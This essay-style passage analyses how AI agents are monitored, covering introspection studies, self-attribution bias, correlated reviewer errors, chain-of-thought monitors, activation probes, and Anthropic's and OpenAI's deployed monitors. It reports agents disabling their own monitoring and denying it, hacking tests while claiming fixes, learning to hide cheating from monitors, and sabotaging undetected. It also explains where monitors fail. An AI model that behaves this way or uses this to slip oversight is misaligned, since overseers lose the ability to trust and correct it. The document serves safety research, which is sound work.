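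Agents also don't always admit what they did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one of them later denied it.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

The privileged access hypothesis holds that self-review can draw on hidden information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as the claim that a model, with suitable prompting or training, can use internal values that nobody could reliably infer from its behaviour, which makes it a better interpreter of itself than an outsider.

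The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tested whether a model could detect a concept placed into its internal values. Lindsey recorded those values while the model read a request to describe one word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average of the values recorded for other words. The difference represented the concept of dust. He then added it to the model's internal values while asking whether the model detected an "injected thought". The model succeeded only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

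With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one. The injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made the model more agreeable. But Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm", and the model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injection.

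A monitor that caught a fifth of faults with no false alarms would be useful alongside other monitors. But a hundred trials without a false alarm can't establish that the false-alarm rate is zero, because that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. For a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, that could mean 300 false alarms a day.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question what the injection test measures. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual whenever he had injected something, so a model could pass just by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model toward a concept without any injection. Four models with publicly available weights often reported an injection on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could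 not test Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic has access to those models' internal values.

They also examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal values. A simple classifier given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

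Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states, as a program with computational reflection does. They point out that a rule could report tampering whenever some internal value passed a threshold, and be right every time, without any such representation. That is a fair objection to the claim that models introspect, but a monitor built on such a rule would still work. The confusion between injections and odd prompts matters more in practice, because an agent that can detect only that something is unusual can't tell whether the cause is a fault in the network or a strange document it has just read.

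A model can also fail to report an internal state that affects its behaviour, even when asked. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state they associate with pain into models. It changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could detect it in the internal values at the place where the models formed their answers. The models could learn to name the state without error, but without that training they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

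Other studies compare a model with an outsider that has the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each learned from one set of examples about itself and another set about the other model. As an outsider, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

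In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same records and reached 0.28. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that a stronger model could explain a weaker one's behaviour better than the weaker one could, although self-explanation had an advantage for one pair of models on one task.

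There is some evidence for the hypothesis. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Binder and others in which models trained to predict their own behavior did better than other models given the same information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when researchers train a model to interpret a network's internal values, starting from that same network usually works best. In *The Quine Test* (2026), a model's introspective description of itself scored 0.904 for fidelity to its choices, while descriptions based on a list of its past choices scored about 0.85. But the descriptions based on the list scored almost the same whether the model itself or another model wrote them.

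On present evidence, the main advantage of self-review is probably that the agent already has the session's context. A developer can give another reviewer that context by passing on the whole session. A fresh copy of the same model will also recompute many of the same internal values as it reads the session.

### The same action, rated as the model's own

Asking an agent about its own action can also bias its answer, regardless of what the agent can detect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

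They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and presented each action in up to three ways:

- In a fresh context, the user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
- In the same turn, the model produces the action and rates it in one response.
- In a later turn, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

They also varied whether the action really came from the model doing the rating, another model, or a person.

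One task was to fix real faults in open-source software. The researchers ran each project's tests to see whether a patch worked, then compared the results with the monitor's ratings. They summarised the comparison as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

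| How the model met its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| In the same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| In a later turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

The drop came mostly from failed patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches when the model rated them as its own. This bias narrowed the gap between the two groups' ratings, whereas raising every rating equally would not have changed the order of the patches.

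A second coding task concerned security. The researchers added comments to the source files that encouraged unsafe code and appeared to come from the software's maintainers. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comments, then asked a model whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

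The computer-use tasks included phishing messages, fake virus warnings and a simulation in which an agent could email confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when judging it as its own action. Changes this large in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The researchers also told models explicitly who had written a patch. In a fresh context, a given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, so a developer can't remove it by adding a sentence that says somebody else did.

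Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of its code, but this didn't consistently change the bias either.

### A fresh context or a different model?

In each of these comparisons, it matters which model did the rating. Khullar and colleagues say the fresh-context score of 0.99 came from a model rating its own patches. If so, the model stayed the same when the score fell to 0.89, and only the way it encountered the patch changed.

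Khullar and colleagues report two other scores of 0.99, from a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written but the conversation presented as Sonnet's own. The bias disappeared, even though the layout was the same. They conclude that the model must somehow recognise its own work. These scores are compared with GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, so both the rater and its relation to the author differ, and the two scores alone could reflect a difference between the models. However, the researchers also had every model rate every other model's patches, and the bias was strongest where a model rated its own.

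Lindsey's work suggests one way a model might recognise its own output. He inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked about it, and Claude called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into Claude's internal activations before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. That fits Khullar and colleagues' explanation, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the bias.

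For code, either a fresh context or a different author was enough to remove most of the bias. The fresh context was more dependable, because in the computer-use tasks some models judged an action leniently when the conversation presented it as theirs, even though someone else had produced it. But when the researchers presented essays by others as the model's own, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average.

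A developer who can do only one of the two should therefore probably start a new conversation rather than use a second model. Claude Code's action reviewer, described earlier, works from its own instructions and view of the session, so it should avoid most of this bias even if the same model runs the agent. AgentSpec's option to have the agent's own model reconsider a flagged action is more exposed to the bias. Confessions also follow the model's answer in the same conversation. The model can therefore access its earlier internal values when it confesses, but this is also the layout that produced the bias. Training for honesty may counteract it, but neither Khullar and colleagues nor Barak and colleagues tested this.

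The results also affect how developers should test monitors. Developers usually use a fixed collection of actions, which is inexpensive and reusable, but the model being tested didn't produce those actions. Suppose a developer finds that the model rates failing patches from such a collection at about 4 out of 10, and so blocks everything rated below 6. If the model rates its own failing patches at 6 or 7 once in use, most of them will go through. A better test has the agent produce the actions itself and rate them in the layout the product will use.

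Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they don't know how large the bias would be in long sessions or when an agent does something seriously harmful unprompted. They found the bias in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and conclude that a model's approval of its own harmful action is weak evidence that it is intentionally covering for itself, and that ruling out such intent doesn't make self-approval safe.

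### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A model has the same blind spots in a fresh context. The usual remedy is to add a second reviewer and stop an action if either reviewer objects. This helps less if both miss the same faults.

Let $p$ be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of faults that both miss is

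$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra overlap. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

$$0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.055$$

or 5.5 per cent of faults, where independent reviewers would both miss 1 per cent.

| Correlation | Faults both miss | Second reviewer's misses among faults the first missed |
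|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column shows why a second reviewer can help less than its solo test results suggest. It is needed only for the faults that the first reviewer misses, and at a correlation of 0.5 it catches fewer than half of those, although it catches nine in ten of all faults when tested alone.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities received the same specification and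 separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million test cases.

Most of the versions were very reliable, and several never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than if their failures had been independent, and on a few cases eight failed at once. The programmers had not copied each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. A vote among several versions can still correct the failures that don't coincide, but having different people write them is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates together.

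Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agreed on their errors more. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who picks two strong models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

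*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. That was lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the mistaken models agreed with each other often enough to outvote it.

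Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure can't be used directly in the formula above because it is based on the size and direction of errors in numerical forecasts, whereas a reviewer either catches a fault or misses it.

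The 87 per cent doesn't fit the formula either. It measures how often models agree once they are wrong, and says nothing about how often they are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two:

$$\frac{\text{both wrong with the same answer}}{\text{at least one wrong}}$$

Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 12, and they give the same answer on 9 of those, so they agree on 75 per cent of their shared errors. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions, so the combined measure is 9/28, or 32 per cent. When reviewers can only approve or refuse, two wrong approvals are always the same answer, so the relevant figure is how often both approve something harmful.

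None of these four studies measured how often two reviewers of an agent's actions miss the same faults. A developer can measure this by planting known faults in the agent's work, having both reviewers check each one in a fresh context, and counting the faults that both approve. If each reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted faults and 6 of those misses are shared, the second reviewer catches 4 of the 10 faults that the first missed. If their misses were independent, it would catch about 9. The developer can then compare those 4 with what a different kind of check would catch, such as running the original tests to find out whether the billing agent has changed one.

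## Monitors that read an AI agent's reasoning and internal states

Before the billing agent edited the test, it may have written in its chain of thought that it couldn't find the bug and would change the test instead. A reviewer that reads this doesn't have to guess whether the test was out of date. The reviewer can be a different model, running on another machine under an account the agent can't access, but its best evidence still comes from inside the agent. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numerical values in the agent's network, also gets its evidence from inside the agent. Both monitors are external in their code, process and permissions, but the agent produces everything they read, and training can change what it produces.

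### What a chain-of-thought monitor does

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model with its own prompt. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared three versions. One receives only the agent's reasoning. An action-only version receives only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. The full version receives both sets of inputs, and OpenAI generally uses it in practice.

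The monitor's prompt contains one specific question, such as whether the agent made the tests pass without fixing the bug, and the monitor outputs yes or no. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that after a "yes", the surrounding program can block the response, replace it with a safer action, or send it for closer review.

Guan and colleagues tested how often monitors' answers are right by giving agents impossible coding tasks, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. In one run, the agent considered tampering with the program's clock and noted that this was "arguably cheating". In another, the agent hacked the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning and told the user that it had implemented the fix. A monitor that read only the reasoning could catch the first run but not the second.

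Their score for monitorability multiplies the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of good runs that it clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 95 per cent of the honest work scores 0.76. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how often the agent cheats, so it can be used to compare frequent and rare cheaters fairly. For the same reason, it can't show what share of alarms would be real in everyday use.

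Some properties are harder to label than cheating. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that a professor favours answer D. Without the hint the model picks D 25 per cent of the time, by guessing, and with it 85 per cent. Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, but at least

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the D answers must be due to it. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least that share of them, and they take marks off if it also reports an influence where there was no hint.

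Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the actions, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which could bias the results because they may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

These results bear on Claude Code's choice to hide the agent's reasoning from its reviewer in case it is persuasive. That risk is real, since Guan and colleagues found a few cases in training where text in an agent's final response had misled their monitors. On average, though, access to the reasoning helped their monitors far more than it hurt them.

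### Why the reasoning contains evidence

Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, which processes each token (a word or part of one) through a stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can use a late layer's result in an early layer only by writing it as a token and reading it back. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks the model must use its chain of thought as working memory.

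On easier tasks, the model writes out its reasoning from habit and could stop doing so. Editing a test takes little thought, so a monitor depends on this habit to catch it. Guan and colleagues saw the difference between easier and harder tasks in an evaluation where every tool failed and the agent only had to claim that it had finished the job. The monitors did miss some lies there, whereas in the other evaluations of this type, nearly all the apparent misses that the researchers checked were labelling errors.

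Even when the model has to write something, it may write only the harmless part of its reasoning or use words in a way that people can't follow. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use language as people do because they learned it from human text. Developers have also usually rewarded reasoning models only for the final result, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

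### From the 2025 experiments to GPT-6 Astra

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a less capable language model to monitor reasoning models for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a reward without doing the task). According to Korbak and colleagues, models that misbehaved often wrote this openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor that read the reasoning could catch more misbehavior than one that watched only actions. Baker and colleagues also studied penalties for bad reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite that work when they warn that such penalties may make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides.

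*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It calls the ability to read a model's reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and describes several ways to lose it. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Much longer training on results alone might let the language drift away from readable English. New architectures might let models do long calculations internally without writing anything. The paper asks developers to measure monitorability and publish the results with each model.

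Early measurements were reassuring. Guan and colleagues followed two large OpenAI training runs and found that monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip midway through one run. Models also had little control over their reasoning. Researchers told more than 13 models to follow rules in their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder, success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent and were below 10 per cent for most models.

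OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed at greater lengths but persisted on two tests. In one of them, adding a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that diagnosis.

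Astra also controls its reasoning far better. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the rule for its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Better control doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which rule the model had to follow and how the researchers measured monitorability. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

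But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could still do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires developers who rely on such monitors to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. This becomes harder to show as models get better at working without written reasoning.

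OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the reasoning didn't contribute, and quite confident that changes to the architecture didn't either. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it might set for other companies to take the technique much further.

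### How activation probes work

An activation probe doesn't need the agent to write anything. Each layer of the network turns a token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. To train an activation probe, a developer collects examples of two kinds, such as conversations where a mistake could seriously harm the user and conversations where it couldn't. The developer runs them through the model, saves the numbers from one layer, and fits a classifier that tells the two kinds apart. The simplest type computes

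$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where $a$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the model itself stays as it was. The output $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

An activation probe takes very little computation. With 5,000 numbers in the list, scoring a token takes about 5,000 multiplications, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process one. The saving depends on reusing the list, which the agent has to compute anyway. The probe also needs access to the model's internals. A customer who rents an agent through an online service can hire an outside firm to read its actions, but usually can't let that firm run a probe. It is therefore hard for an organisation other than the developer to run this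 kind of monitor.

Several tests have found that activation probes do as well as language models that need far more compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations and tested them on varied real ones that differed from the training set. Their average AUROC was above 0.91 (guessing scores 0.5), comparable to that of monitors built from medium-sized language models. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes on the model Gemma 3 27B were better at recognising harmful prompts than GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. Those three models are now small or old, and recognising a harmful prompt is easier than recognising that an agent is quietly sabotaging its task.

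An activation probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can also miss most high-stakes conversations. If the scores of high-stakes and ordinary conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a probe set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of the ordinary ones catches only about a third of the high-stakes ones. At the company with one harmful action a day among 10,000, it would raise one real alarm every three days, along with about three hundred false ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more computation. That suits these figures, but the cases the probe misses would never reach the second monitor. A lower threshold would miss fewer cases but send more conversations to the second monitor.

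High scores can also come from the wrong feature. If every deceptive example in the training set is longer than the honest ones, the classifier may learn to detect length. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a classifier that scored 0.998 but may not have identified malicious content, and a case where acting on the verdicts of a monitor that scored 0.94 could make an agent less successful. It lists staleness after model updates as a separate problem. The weights $w$ are fitted to one version of the network and may no longer detect the same feature after further training.

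### When training penalises the alarm

A developer could use either monitor to train an agent not to cheat, by subtracting points whenever the monitor raises an alarm. But the agent can also lose fewer points by learning to cheat in ways that don't set off the alarm.

Suppose the billing agent cheats in 10 per cent of training tasks. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the cheating and 1 per cent of the honest work, so it flags

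$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 9.9\%$$

of all runs. The developer penalises every flag, and after more training the monitor flags only 1.9 per cent. Two quite different agents could produce this result:

| | Before | Agent cheats less | Agent reveals less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 90% | 90% | 9.9% |
| **All runs flagged** | **9.9%** | **1.9%** | **1.9%** |
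| Runs with unflagged cheating | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |

The developer sees only the row in bold. Unflagged cheating has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level in one case and risen ninefold in the other. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever earned more points, and the agent earned more when it edited the test without saying so than when it disclosed the edit.

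Guan and colleagues deliberately produced the second kind of change. They rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini when its later actions were hard to predict from its reasoning. At first the model mostly wrote less. Later its reasoning stopped getting shorter but monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". In another run they penalised the model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in only one of their 13 evaluations. They suspect the penalty had little effect because those topics rarely came up during training, and they did not run enough variations to make strong claims.

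To tell the two agents in the table apart, the developer needs to measure the rate of cheating independently of the monitor that supplied the penalty. Impossible tasks make this possible, because an agent that passes the test must have cheated, whatever it wrote. But they detect only misconduct that somebody has thought to build a test for. The narrow penalty changed the result of only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran fewer could easily have missed its effect.

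### Keeping the verdict out of training

Everything in the table can happen without the agent touching the monitor. The monitor could run on another company's hardware, meet all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and still end up in the last column. Those requirements stop the agent from altering or bypassing the monitor, but training changes the agent and therefore the reasoning or internal values that the monitor receives. As a result, the monitor's alarms can become less and less informative even if its code stays the same.

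The important protection here is keeping the monitor's verdict from influencing the agent's reward, wherever the monitor runs. Even a check inside the agent's own process stays informative if training never uses its results. Training on an external monitor's results can make them uninformative. This separation between monitoring and training is in addition to the six kinds that applied to a monitor and a running system.

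OpenAI's stated practice follows this reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that the company doesn't apply direct pressure to the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so the automated graders that assign rewards shouldn't receive the chain of thought. They call the boundary between reasoning and answer "porous", because the same network writes both and pressure to make answers look good can spill over into the reasoning. They also mention deliberative alignment, a training method that rewards chains of thought for their content in one of its steps.

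Companies have also trained against chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had already been affected by a smaller error of the same kind. Redwood Research adds that if a company uses such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model may inherit some of the obscurity. It praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI has disclosed that graders saw the reasoning in some of its own training runs. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis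 of the consequences.

It isn't known how much exposure causes lasting harm, and Korbak and colleagues list this as an open question. The weak effect of the narrow penalty suggests that a little exposure may do little harm, but also that harm could occur without showing up in a general monitorability score.

A monitor's findings can also influence training indirectly, through developers' decisions. Suppose developers use a monitor to find tasks where agents cheat, fix those tasks, and train again. No grader has seen any reasoning, but the developers fix only the flaws that agents wrote about, so the flaws that agents exploited without mentioning them stay in the training set. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a form of evolutionary pressure across training runs. Discarding every model that triggers many alarms would have a similar effect. Choosing models by their monitorability score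 is safer because the score falls when an agent misbehaves undetected, but an agent can still score well if the tests are narrow.

A developer who keeps the monitor's verdict out of training gives up what may be a good way of teaching the agent to behave. Korbak and colleagues accept that some supervision of reasoning might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. OpenAI's confessions, which have a separate reward for honesty, are one attempt to avoid this trade-off. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead trains models to write chains of thought that are easier to monitor. In its reinforcement-learning version, one Qwen model provides the judgements during training, and three other models, from Qwen, Meta and OpenAI, measure the result. If a single model did both, an improvement might only mean that the agent had learned that model's preferences. The second Qwen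 model is the weakest check of the three because it may share the training judge's preferences.

Astra shows that this kind of separation isn't sufficient either. Its monitorability fell even though, if OpenAI is right, there was no significant direct grading of its reasoning. An agent that can do more without writing out its reasoning will leave the monitor less to read, regardless of who sees the reasoning during training.

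### Would several unlike signals be harder to shift?

One natural response is to use several monitors that rely on different evidence. If suspicious reasoning is penalised, the billing agent learns to leave out the sentence about changing the test, but the edited test is still in the record of its actions, and the internal values that led to the edit may still be recognisable. To escape all three monitors, the agent would have to change its reasoning, actions and internal values together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI already runs activation classifiers alongside its chain-of-thought monitoring.

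In a partial test of this, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage during a real coding task and hide it. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past a monitor that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did far better, and Astra almost never succeeded undetected against a monitor that saw everything and was tuned to catch as much as possible. That supports the reply, at least for sabotage that leaves visible traces. OpenAI's production monitoring was less strict, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

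The ordinary evaluations, where nobody told Astra to hide anything, are less encouraging. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the monitor that saw both actions and reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths. The gain from the actions didn't make up for the loss from the reasoning. Some of that gain also wasn't real. In one test Astra scored better because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in two others OpenAI traced the difference largely to the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

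Monitoring an agent's actions adds almost nothing for some kinds of misconduct. As OpenAI points out, an agent that deliberately does poor research acts the same as one that isn't capable of better. Once the agent's reasoning stops revealing such misconduct, only its internal activations are left to monitor. Probes that read these activations might fill the gap, and OpenAI is investigating them. But the accuracy figures above come from frozen models, so they don't show whether a probe keeps working on a model that was penalised during training for triggering it. Training adjusts the weights that produce the activations, so the argument in the table applies to them as well.

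The reply is much stronger if the developer keeps at least one of the signals out of training. In the billing example, the developer could add a monitor that checks only the agent's actions, catches 60 per cent of the cheating, and flags 1 per cent of honest work. Before the penalty, this monitor flags 6.9 per cent of runs. After it, the figure falls to 1.6 per cent if the agent really cheats less, but stays at 6.9 per cent if the agent only reveals less in its reasoning. In the second case, the developer can see that something is wrong even though the penalised monitor now flags few runs. The action monitor misses 40 per cent of the cheating, so it would be inadequate on its own, but it can still show whether the other monitor has stopped working.

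The second monitor can do this only while the developer keeps its results out of training. If the developer sees the 6.9 per cent and keeps retraining the agent until that figure falls too, those decisions make the second monitor part of training, and a third will be needed to find out what the agent learned.

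## How AI developers monitor deployed agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both use language models to monitor working agents. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic hides that reasoning from the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. Both companies have described their monitors in some detail, and OpenAI has had to explain why its monitoring didn't prevent a serious breach in July 2026.

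### Approving actions one at a time

In auto mode, many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier that monitors it. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Only the third tier, which includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and starting sub-agents, goes to the classifier. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the agent could use it to skip the classifier.

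Anthropic withholds the agent's messages, its reasoning and the results that tools return, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Suppose the billing agent opens a file with a planted instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address. The instruction can't mislead the classifier, which never receives the file, but the classifier can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. However, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never gave that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

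Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input made it worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

How much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor seems to depend on what the monitor checks for. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning greatly improves a monitor, but the monitors in its study mostly checked for misconduct such as cheating on a test, and the agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of that. Claude Code's classifier checks whether the user permitted an action, which the agent's reasoning can't establish.

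The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no with a single token and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
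|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Across 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from 850 to 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

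After a block, the agent can try something else. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it ends the program if no user is present. The limit matters because every retry is another chance to get past the classifier. If an agent kept attempting a harmful action in different forms, and each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of approval, the chance of success before three consecutive blocks would be

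$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has recognised one version of an action is likely to recognise the next.

### Compared with what?

Auto mode replaces human approval, which was a weak monitor in practice. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

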